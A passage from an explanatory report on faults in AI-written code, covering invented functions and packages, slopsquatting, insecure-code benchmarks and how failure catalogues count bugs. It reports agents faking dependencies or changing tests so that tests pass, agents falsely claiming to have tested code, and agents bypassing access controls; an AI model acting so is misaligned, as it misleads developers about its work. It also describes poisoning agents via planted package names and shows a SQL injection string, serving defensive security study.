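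Agent code that passes thorough tests seems to be almost as good to build on as human code. The agents could retry each request until their code passed, so this doesn't mean that they make as few mistakes as people. When an earlier mistake remained in the project, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than they failed the same request on the developers' version.

### Counting papers instead of bugs

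A literature review might seem the best way to settle which faults are most common. Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of bugs in AI-generated code and ranked the types by how many studies reported each one:

| Bug type | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Functional, such as wrong output | 106 |
| Stability, including crashes, slow code and poor maintainability | 75 |
| Syntax | 61 |
| System, such as memory errors | 37 |
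| Test code | 12 |
| Unspecified | 10 |

This ranking counts how many papers report each kind of bug, rather than how many bugs they found. A study that found one syntax error among a thousand faults adds one to the syntax row, as does a study that found 900. The catalogue by Tambon and colleagues counts once under functional bugs and once under syntax bugs, although only 30 of its 491 labels are for syntax errors. Syntax bugs appear in 48 percent of the studies, so researchers often encounter some, but this doesn't mean that they make up close to half of all bugs.

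The ranking also depends on what researchers chose to study. GPT models appear in 85 percent of the papers, and Python is the most common language by far. Vulnerabilities have no separate row because the review excluded papers that focus mainly on security, a topic other reviews already cover.

Adding up the bugs in all the papers wouldn't solve the problem, because the largest automatic analysis would dominate the total. Liu and colleagues found almost 900 code smells for every label that Tambon and colleagues assigned by hand. In a combined total, unused variables alone would outnumber all the misread tasks and missing corner cases in Tambon and colleagues' catalogue by about 160 to one.

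## Invented functions and packages

Invented APIs rank near the top of some catalogues of failures and near the bottom of others. Yet researchers can count them more exactly than most failures, because they only have to check whether a name exists and don't have to decide what the developer wanted.

### Plausible names

A language model writes code by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Library names follow patterns, so a likely name is usually a real one, but not always. The Python library pandas has functions called `read_csv` and `read_json`, so a model that needs to read a file in the JSONL format may write `read_jsonl`. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give this call as an example of an invented function. In the birthday service, it might appear like this:

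```python
import pandas

customers = pandas.read_jsonl("customers.jsonl")
customers = customers.append(new_customers)
```

pandas has no `read_jsonl`; it reads such files with `read_json` and the option `lines=True`. The last line has a different problem. `append` used to work, but pandas 2.0 removed it, so this is an outdated interface. Models make such mistakes because they learn from code written for many versions of a library. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, point out that training has no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart. In current pandas, either line would stop the program with the same type of error, so only the library's history shows which call was invented and which was outdated.

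A wrong attribute is one that the object lacks, although other objects may have it. In JavaScript, `name.length` gives the length of a piece of text, but text in Python has no such attribute. Tambon and colleagues counted wrong attributes separately, so their 9.57 percent figure for hallucinated objects leaves out some calls to things that don't exist.

A model can also invent a package, a bundle of code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads a nonexistent package, `@opentelemetry/auto`, and on the next line a real one, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

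Few invented packages are simple misspellings. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. In another test, 8.7 percent of the invented Python names matched real JavaScript packages.

### Checking whether a name exists

Cipollone and colleagues built a table of which functions exist in each of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for scientific computing and machine learning. They counted a function as present only if they found it in both the official documentation and the installed library. They could not resolve conflicts between these two sources in 3.4 percent of the table's cells. A program can use the table to sort every wrong call into one of three groups: the function exists but isn't the intended one, it exists only in another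 version, or it has never existed in any version covered.

*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compares this kind of lookup with a language model acting as judge. In its tests, the lookup raised no false alarms, while the judge wrongly flagged 8 valid uses in one set of code changes and 10 in another. The judge also missed 8 inventions in each set. The lookup missed some too, for example when an invented method had the same name as a real one that takes different arguments.

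Checking packages takes more steps. Churilov's procedure was roughly this:

1. Collect the names from install commands and from the import lines that load code into a program.
2. Discard names that aren't packages, such as file paths and modules that come with the language.
3. Match import names to packages. The line `import yaml`, for instance, is correct although the package is called PyYAML.
4. Look up each remaining name in the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and count it as absent only if all the lookups agree.
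5. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the time when the model wrote the name. A package that somebody registered afterwards was still an invention at the time.

Mistakes in these steps can change the result considerably. Churilov originally used an older, fixed list of packages and counted import names as package names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new procedure reduced the number of apparent inventions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 it removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The rates for all five models fell by about a fifth.

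The second step has caused more trouble in other studies. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages had inflated hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

A company's private packages aren't in a public registry either, so this procedure would count them as invented. That hardly matters for answers to public programming questions, but it could greatly inflate the count in a study of the company's own code. The procedure can also miscount packages that their owners have renamed or deleted. Deleted packages seem to be a rare problem, since Spracklen and colleagues traced only 133 of the 76,489 Python names they counted as invented to packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

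A registry check can also miss an error when the recommended package exists but is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, describes a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The developer needed `tabula-py`.

### Packages in 576,000 code samples

Spracklen and colleagues ran the largest early study of invented packages. About half their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. They had a language model write the rest, each based on the description of a widely downloaded package. They tested 16 models, all now obsolete: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and 13 open models, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral.

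Install commands appeared in only 7 percent of the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task needed. The results mostly show how often a model invents package names when asked for them, which is slightly different from how often invented packages appear in its code.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7 percent didn't exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent. The lowest rate among open models was 13.63 percent.

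To test whether the invented names were random, the researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced one and reran each prompt ten times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43 percent of cases and did not reappear at all in 39 percent. Of the invented names, 81 percent were each produced by only one model.

### How far the rates have fallen

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. None of these is among the strongest models now. Cipollone and colleagues tested a different skill. They removed one library call from real project code and asked models to fill it in without tools, given the library version and a description of the function. The last three rows of the table cover only functions that changed between versions.

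| What the model had to name | Invented by older models | Invented by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Packages, commercial models | 5.2% (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.6–5.0% (four models) |
| Packages, open models | 21.7% (13 models) | 4.8% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| PyTorch functions | 15.6% (GPT-4.1) | 3.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| SciPy functions | 7.3% (GPT-4.1) | 0.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| NumPy functions | 6.2% (GPT-4.1) | 1.2% (GPT-5.5) |

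Models now invent functions much less often, but the commercial models' rates of inventing packages have hardly improved, if at all. The three GPT models in the older study had rates of 3.59, 4.05 and 5.76 percent, an unweighted average of about 4.5 percent. The five models in Churilov's study also average about 4.5 percent.

This comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the code and install commands rather than asking the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public for over a year, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better than they should. The fall for open models is partly due to model size, since DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than any model in the older open group.

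Here too, the models' ranking depends on the unit. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02 percent) but the lowest per response (2.15 percent), mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts. Excluding those prompts raises its rate per response to about 3.1 percent, which is no longer the lowest.

Fan and colleagues report much higher figures. In their test, 32.2 percent of GPT-5.2's coding responses and 25.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's contained an invented package, import or function call. The test used deliberately obscure requests, such as naming five libraries in the language Scala that do one specialized job. It also counted whole responses rather than individual calls. If each response makes ten calls, and each call independently has a 3.5 percent chance of being invented, about 30 percent of responses will contain at least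 one invented call.

With web search, GPT-5.2's figure halved to 15.8 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose to 29.0 percent. With 600 responses in each condition, the rise could be chance, but there is no sign of a large improvement. A language model judged these answers, so the figures are less exact than a lookup would give. TrendAI, a security company, ran 100 tasks and found that coding agents with live web search invented about half as many packages as models alone. The agents still invented one or two names on some complex requests.

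Cipollone and colleagues suggest that access to documentation isn't a complete solution because an agent looks something up only when it detects a possible gap in its knowledge, and a plausible function name gives little sign of one. Telling the models which library version to use didn't make their calls more accurate, but describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

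### First attempts and finished code

An agent that runs its code usually gets an error as soon as it calls an invented function. An invented package usually causes an error even earlier, during installation. The agent can then look up the right name and correct the code, often before the developer has read any of it.

The share of faults that are invented calls can therefore differ greatly between first attempts and finished code. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions, of which 40 call something invented and another 40 have incorrect logic. Running the code exposes 38 of the invented calls but only 10 of the logic errors, and the agent repairs all of these. Invented calls made up half the faults in the model's first attempts, but only 2 of the 32 faults (6 percent) in the code the developer receives.

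Most of the rates above describe first attempts, since the models couldn't run their code. The issue reports and commits in earlier sections mostly involve code that had already been through some repair. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) proposes measuring both stages. It separates an agent's first code and list of required packages from its later repairs, then compares the packages the agent listed with those it installed and those the program used. The comparison can reveal a program that works on the agent's computer but fails elsewhere because the list is incomplete.

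Some invented calls go unnoticed because nobody runs the line that contains them. Python doesn't check that a function exists until it reaches the call. If a birthday service has a special branch for leap days, an invented function there might not cause an error until 29 February. An invented option can go unnoticed even longer, because some functions accept any option and ignore the ones they don't recognize.

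Calls to the wrong real function are even harder to catch because they may run without an error. For the NumPy functions in the table, GPT-5.5 chose a real function other than the intended one in 13.0 percent of cases and invented a function in 1.2 percent. Some of the real functions may have worked just as well, but a catalogue would probably list the others as incorrect logic.

An agent can also make the error disappear without solving the problem. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they had no credentials to download. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests, so the correct response was to report that the setup was impossible. If an agent wrote a fake replacement, every name in the finished code would exist and every test might pass.

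### When somebody registers the name

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and put malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds instead of returning an error, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The most useful names to an attacker are those that models invent repeatedly, and Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented.

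The best-known case was a harmless demonstration. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package, `huggingface-cli`, and published an empty package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. It probably reached far fewer developers, because PyPI's download figures include automated builds and copies made by mirror sites.

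In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido claimed the package name `react-codeshift`, which appears to blend the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido reports that the name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for agents, and that real agents had been trying to run it. Nobody had planted the name on purpose. In July, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

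Few invented names seem to have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

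Documentation that an agent reads can create the same risk. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in files meant to guide AI tools on 120 web domains. An agent that follows such a file could install an attacker's package without inventing anything.

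## Insecure code

A vulnerability, unlike a call to an invented function, can sit in running code for years without causing an error. Developers therefore rarely report vulnerabilities as failures of their assistants, and most of what researchers know about how often they occur comes from deliberately looking for them.

Security researchers sort vulnerabilities with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. A separate system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each published vulnerability a number.

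The CWE list is a tree that runs from broad types to specific ones, so one mistake can belong to several types. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopping-list program that asks how many items the user wants and reserves that much memory without checking the number. The mistake counts as improper input validation, as a more specific type for unchecked quantities, and as another for excessive memory use. Percentages by CWE type therefore depend on how specific the chosen types are.

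### A query that passes its tests

Suppose the birthday service needs a function that looks up customers by name:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function inserts the name into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A test that looks up "Ada" gets Ada's record, and a test with a name that no customer has gets an empty list, so both pass. But if somebody types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box, the command becomes:

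```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's record. This weakness is SQL injection, or CWE-89. The remedy is to send the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
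```

Customers will probably trigger the leap-day crash eventually, because some are born on 29 February. Normal use is unlikely to expose the SQL injection flaw, because no customer is named `' OR '1'='1`. The name O'Brien does crash the first version, because the apostrophe ends the text early, but the developer would probably report that as a problem with apostrophes rather than a security flaw.

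Even if a developer recognized the vulnerability, it would be hard to record in the catalogues as insecure code. Stack Overflow's 2025 list of frustrations had no option for insecure code, and none of the seven symptoms in Tang and colleagues' study of session logs is about security. A developer's objection to this query would probably count as a faulty implementation, or as a constraint violation if the developer had asked for safe queries. Al Hasan and Biswas have a category called authorization bypass, but it covers agents that got around access controls themselves, not agents that wrote code with weak controls.

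### How a security test produces a rate

To measure how often assistants write insecure code, researchers give them requests that are easy to answer insecurely. They check the answers with a scanner, by hand, or by attacking the running program. The rate is the percentage of answers that contain a vulnerability.

Pearce and colleagues tested an early preview of GitHub Copilot in 2021. From MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types, they used the 18 they could test. For each type they wrote three incomplete programs that did not yet contain the weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. This gave 1,084 usable programs, of which 477 (44 percent) had the weakness. Across these and further experiments on SQL injection and hardware design, about 40 percent of 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

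The researchers looked only for the weakness each scenario was meant to test. In a scenario testing for SQL injection, they would count a login function as secure if it prevented injection but stored passwords badly. They also counted unfinished code as secure unless it was definitely vulnerable. Both choices lower the reported rate of insecure code. They didn't check whether the code worked, so code that deleted the wrong record could also count as secure.

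The study used three scenarios for each type of weakness, regardless of how often developers would meet it in their work, so the results can't show which weaknesses are most common in practice. The study can only compare how often Copilot produced each type in those scenarios. Copilot left out a check for failed memory allocation, or something similar, in 58 of 66 programs, but only 12 of 63 programs were open to cross-site scripting. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays text from a user without making it harmless, so an attacker can submit a script that runs in other people's browsers.

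### Veracode's 45 percent

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, produced a similar figure in 2025. According to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, the company took existing functions, replaced part of each with a comment describing the missing code, and had models fill the gap. Forty-five percent of the results had a known security flaw.

The requests don't mention security, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the tests use models without the tools or human review that a coding agent might have. The failure rate was 44 percent in July 2026 and 38 percent in October. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the rate varies widely between the four flaws tested. The table compares those results with those of Pearce and colleagues, who also tested two of the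 four flaws.

| Flaw | Copilot, 2021 | Veracode, July 2026 | Veracode, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 58% insecure | 17% | 16.3% |
| Weak cryptography | – | 13% | 12.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 19% | 85% | 82% |
| Log injection | – | 88% | 87.4% |

Log injection happens when unfiltered user text reaches a log file, which can let an attacker forge entries. The July figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

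In 2021, AI coding assistants had a higher failure rate for SQL injection than for cross-site scripting, but the reverse is now true. Models have probably improved at writing database queries, but they are unlikely to have become four times worse at preventing cross-site scripting. The tests and programming languages also differ. In one of the 2021 scenarios, Copilot passed a username to a page template, and the researchers counted this as secure because the template might make the text harmless. A stricter rule would have given a higher failure rate for the same code.

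The improvement from 44 to 38 percent is also less certain than it looks. Vonk found that the 18 models in the October test passed 62.1 percent of tasks on average, but that the pass rates for the four flaws averaged only 50.4 percent and those for the four languages only 52.9 percent. Having more tasks in some languages than others could explain the higher overall average only if no more than about 6 percent of the tasks were in Java, because the pass rate was 31 percent for Java and at most 64 percent for any other language.

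The July report has a similar inconsistency. Coding-specialized models averaged 51 percent and general-purpose models 52 percent, but the overall pass rate was 56 percent, which no weighting of the two groups could produce. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the overall figure. Averaged across the four flaws, the pass rate rose by only about one point between July and October, and the October test included seven more models.

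In October, Veracode (2026) called the top score of 73 percent a record, five points above the previous high of 68. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini the previous November. Such discrepancies don't affect the main pattern, because the differences between flaws are far larger. Veracode sells a remedy for insecure code, so independent tests deserve more weight.

### Code that has to work and be secure

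A model can get a perfect security score by writing a function that does nothing, so newer benchmarks also test whether the code works. Their percentages can have different denominators. *MACGen* (2026) describes two benchmarks that calculate the security score from only the code that compiles, but calculate the share of code that is both working and secure from all answers. If 50 of 100 answers compile and 40 of those are secure, the security score is 80 percent, but at most 40 percent of the answers can be both working and secure.

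The largest recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), started from 150 known vulnerabilities, most of them in public projects. For each, the researchers removed the vulnerable code and had an agent rewrite it from a specification that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent had to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450. Hidden tests then checked the code's functionality and attacked the running program. The researchers had to write new tests because many existing ones only searched the text of the code, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment.

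Two smaller tests give very different results. *SecureVibeBench*, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes, also uses historical vulnerabilities. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5.

| Test | Tasks | Agents | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
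| Wu and colleagues | 450, in seven languages | Six | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
| *SecureVibeBench* | 105, in C and C++ | Five, with five models | – | 23.8% for the best pairing |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 | Claude Code | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between 25 and 87 percent. Wu and colleagues deliberately favored vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, and every task came from a place where the existing code had been insecure. Their result shows how agents handle difficult cases and doesn't estimate how often ordinary agent-written code is secure.

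The benchmark shows that passing a functional test is weak evidence that code is secure. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code for 89.1 percent of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 24.7 percent. About 72 percent of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own, and the code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a parser's default settings, so an attacker could use a file to control which of the program's classes were created. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same parser and passed.

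The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of weakness. The table combines all six agents.

| Weakness family | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as writing past the end of a buffer | 34.3% |
| File paths, such as escaping from a permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Loading untrusted data as program objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
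| Tricking a server into sending requests for the attacker | 2.4% |
| Revealing information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents often avoid weaknesses that careful programming would prevent, for example by checking that a number is within range, but do much worse when security depends on a policy that the specification doesn't state, such as which users may see a phone number. This is plausible, though the two lowest rows cover only seven and eight vulnerabilities.

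The mix of weaknesses also affects comparisons between languages. Agents produced working and secure solutions for 30 percent of the C tasks and 10.4 percent of the PHP tasks. But nearly all the C tasks concerned memory safety, which agents handled best, so the figures don't show that agents write safer C than PHP.

The agents wrote working, secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one function. Wu and colleagues think this may be because the code around a missing function leads an agent to reproduce the original design, including its flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how surrounding code influences agents. Pearce and colleagues had already seen something similar in Copilot. When it had to write a check for whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 completions contained hard-coded credentials,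 but only one of 22 did when the program already loaded its database password from the computer's settings, a recommended practice.

Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code to every task and retested four agents. Three improved by 15 to 21 percentage points, with GPT-5.6-Sol reaching 46.2 percent, and their code worked about as often as before. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved by only about one point.

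A similar request helped Claude Code less in the 48-task test. The share of its code that was secure rose from 87.1 to 91.2 percent, but the share that worked fell from 94.2 to 88.8 percent. The share that was both secure and working rose only from 86.7 to 87.9 percent. There was less room for improvement because most of the code was already secure.

Repeated attempts helped little. Claude Code tried each of the 48 tasks five times. Without the security request, it produced a working, secure solution at least once for 87.5 percent of them, barely more than its average for a single attempt, and it failed all five times on the other six. Developers who compare several answers from the same model may therefore find the same vulnerability in all of them.

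### A rate among chosen tasks

The tasks in a security test like Veracode's all give the model a chance to introduce a vulnerability, while much ordinary programming, such as renaming a button, gives it little or no chance. Veracode's 45 percent therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of AI-written code is insecure, though people often summarize it that way.

Suppose developers give an assistant 1,000 tasks, of which 10 percent are relevant to security, and the assistant introduces a vulnerability in 45 percent of those:

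1,000 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 45 insecure results

If the other 900 tasks cause no vulnerabilities, 4.5 percent of all results are insecure. The 10 percent share of security-relevant tasks is made up, and the true share surely differs between projects. For example, a payment system has far more security-relevant tasks than a program that draws charts.

A low percentage of insecure results can still mean that nearly every project is vulnerable. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, ten of them relevant to security, and each of those ten independently has a 45 percent chance of producing insecure code. On average, only 4.5 percent of the results would be insecure, but the chance of at least one vulnerability in the project would be 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7 percent. Real mistakes aren't independent, since an assistant that writes one unsafe query will probably write others, so somewhat more projects would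 have no vulnerabilities. A project's owner still has more reason to care about the chance that the project is vulnerable than about the percentage of insecure results.

The 45 percent figure also depends on the mix of security-relevant tasks. At Veracode's July rates, 80 database tasks and 20 tasks that display users' text would give about 31 insecure results. Swapping those proportions would give about 71.

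### Vulnerabilities in published code

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by scanning code from real projects, but then they have to find out which parts an assistant wrote. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories for comments that named an AI tool, and counted the code from that line onward as AI-generated. They scanned it with CodeQL, the tool Pearce and colleagues used. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), they found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of 7,703 files.

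This is much lower than 45 percent, as expected for files that weren't chosen for their security risks. The figure is an imprecise measure of vulnerabilities because the scan included rules about maintainability and reliability and could miss flaws for which CodeQL has no rule. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may also differ from those who don't. The static analysis by Liu and colleagues used yet another unit, finding new security issues in 1.7 percent of AI-assisted commits.

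More recent studies identify AI-written code from commit records, where tools such as Claude Code often add themselves as co-authors. In a search for C and C++ functions, *LLMVul* (2026) found such marks in 7,018 of 321,000 commits, or 2.2 percent. Veracode says AI writes about half of all committed code in organizations that have adopted it. The two figures cover different populations, and many AI-written commits carry no mark. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex CLI leaves no trackable mark by default, and that squash merges, which combine several commits into one, can erase the marks other tools leave. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that using a single detection method can undercount Claude Code's commits by a factor of up to 30.

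Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* checks whether published vulnerabilities came from AI coding tools. The researchers say they look for the commit that fixed a vulnerability, then trace the repaired lines to the commits that introduced them. If one of those commits bears an AI tool's signature, a language model judges whether it caused the vulnerability. From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

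In one case, OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders. But it checked the sender's display name, which the sender could change, so attackers could get messages accepted by setting their display name to an approved ID. The code would have passed a test with honest users.

The 78 cases are 0.17 percent of the 46,831 security advisories the tracker had scanned. Only 24 percent of the advisories came with a fix that the researchers could trace, and the 78 cases are about 0.7 percent of those. Neither figure is AI's share of vulnerabilities, because the other advisories include an unknown number of cases where an AI tool left no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the count is a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared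 to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm AI's involvement in only about 20. If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300, the tracker found about one case in 15.

One project can also account for much of the list. Five of the ten most recent entries in March concerned OpenClaw, so a ranking of weakness types based on those ten would be skewed toward that program's weaknesses.

The number of AI-linked vulnerabilities rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. That may reflect more AI-written code, more tools that sign their commits, or more people looking for flaws. More searching alone can greatly raise the count. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organizations published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026,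 about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding vulnerabilities. Many of those flaws may have been in the code for years.

Some published vulnerabilities aren't real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, yet they still reached the US government's official database. Georgia Tech's tracker probably excludes most such entries, because an invented flaw has no fix to trace.

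### The missing human baseline

Researchers would need to give assistants and people the same tasks to show that assistants write less secure code. Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included a human group. The original code in Wu and colleagues' study can't substitute for one, because the researchers chose it for its vulnerabilities. It would fail every security test, so even the weakest agent would look better than the original developers. If the researchers had instead chosen tasks that those developers had handled securely, the developers would have scored 100 percent.

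Agents also introduce some vulnerabilities by repeating flaws in the code they learned from. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failures from each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw.

Studies of real projects seem to disagree about how AI-written code compares with human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier to tell the two apart in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Some weakness types were overrepresented in the AI-written code, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that human bug fixes followed agents' commits less often than expected by chance.

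Both findings can be true. The second covers bugs of every kind, and nobody fixes a vulnerability that hasn't been discovered. *AI Code in the Wild* found that AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. If AI code has fewer vulnerabilities per commit, that may be because AI is given easier work. A weakness type that is overrepresented in AI code may also make up a larger share of its vulnerabilities without occurring at a higher rate.

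## What a reported share says about true frequency

Invented APIs make up from 0.6 to almost 10 percent of recorded failures, depending on who recorded them. The main catalogues differ just as much on other types of failure.

| Source | What one count is | Leading type | Invented APIs | Incorrect logic | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | A respondent who ticked a problem | Almost-right solutions, 66% | No option | No separate option | No option |
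| Zhang and colleagues | A closed bug in one of three agents | Functionality, 67.0% | 0.6% | Incorrect output, 3.1% | No category for code the agents write |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A harmful incident in an issue tracker | Broken instructions, 40.4% | 1.8% | Left out unless it did operational harm | Authorization bypass, 18.3%, covers only agents' own actions |
| Tang and colleagues | An episode a developer objected to | Constraint violations, 38.33% | Part of faulty implementation | Part of faulty implementation, 17.82% | No category |
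| Tambon and colleagues | A label on code that failed its tests | Misinterpretation, 20.77% | Hallucinated objects, 9.57% | Four patterns, 51% together | No category |
| Liu and colleagues | An issue that static analysis found | Code smells, 89.3% | No separate category | Mostly undetectable | 4.7% |

Only the static analysis reports a separate share for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues list 66 security bugs, or 1.7 percent, but these are flaws in the agents themselves, such as a way to bypass the limits on which files an agent may open.

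### One failure in six catalogues

Suppose a developer asks an agent to load the birthday service's customer list. The agent writes the invented call from earlier, `pandas.read_jsonl("customers.jsonl")`, and says it has tested the import. The developer runs the program, gets an error and complains. The agent corrects the line.

In the Stack Overflow survey, this developer might tick "almost right" and perhaps the option about slower debugging. If they already had reason to tick both because of an earlier failure, this one would not change their answers.

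The developer probably never files an issue, because the agent has already repaired the failure. If the developer did file one, Zhang and colleagues would probably discard it as an ordinary wrong answer from the model. If they kept it, they would classify the root cause as a hallucinated feature, but they could classify the symptom as "simulated/non-functional execution", which covers the model's false claims to have done something. Al Hasan and Biswas could label the event as both API hallucination and deception, but only if it did operational harm, such as taking the live service down.

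Tang and colleagues would record two symptoms for such an episode, faulty implementation and inaccurate self-reporting. This combination is fairly ordinary, and the two symptoms appeared in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would have if they were unrelated. The invented function would be counted only under the broader category of faulty code.

Tambon and colleagues would see only the code, not the false claim about testing. They would probably label the call a wrong attribute rather than a hallucinated object, because pandas is a real module and their definition of a wrong attribute includes things a real module lacks. Their example of a hallucinated object is a call to `find_path_to_glob`, a helper function that nobody had written. Liu and colleagues would not find the error, because the developer committed the corrected line.

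### From failures to reports

Differences in labeling explain part of the disagreement between catalogues. The rest comes from failures that never enter them. A simple model describes this loss for each type:

reports = occurrences × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported once noticed

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 failures of three types (all numbers in this example are made up). Developers notice nearly all the invented functions but seldom bother to report them. They rarely notice insecure code, but take it seriously when they do.

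| Type | Failures | Noticed | Reported once noticed | Reports | Share of failures | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect logic | 600 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 120 | 60% | 69% |
| Invented API | 250 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 47.5 | 25% | 27% |
| Insecure code | 150 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15% | 4% |

(The half reports are averages over many such sets of failures.)

Insecure code falls from 15 percent of failures to about 4 percent of reports. An insecure result has a 5 percent chance of producing a report (0.1 × 0.5), while the average failure has a 17.5 percent chance, because 175 of the 1,000 lead to one. Multiplying the true share by the ratio of these chances gives the reported share:

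15% × 0.05 / 0.175 ≈ 4.3%

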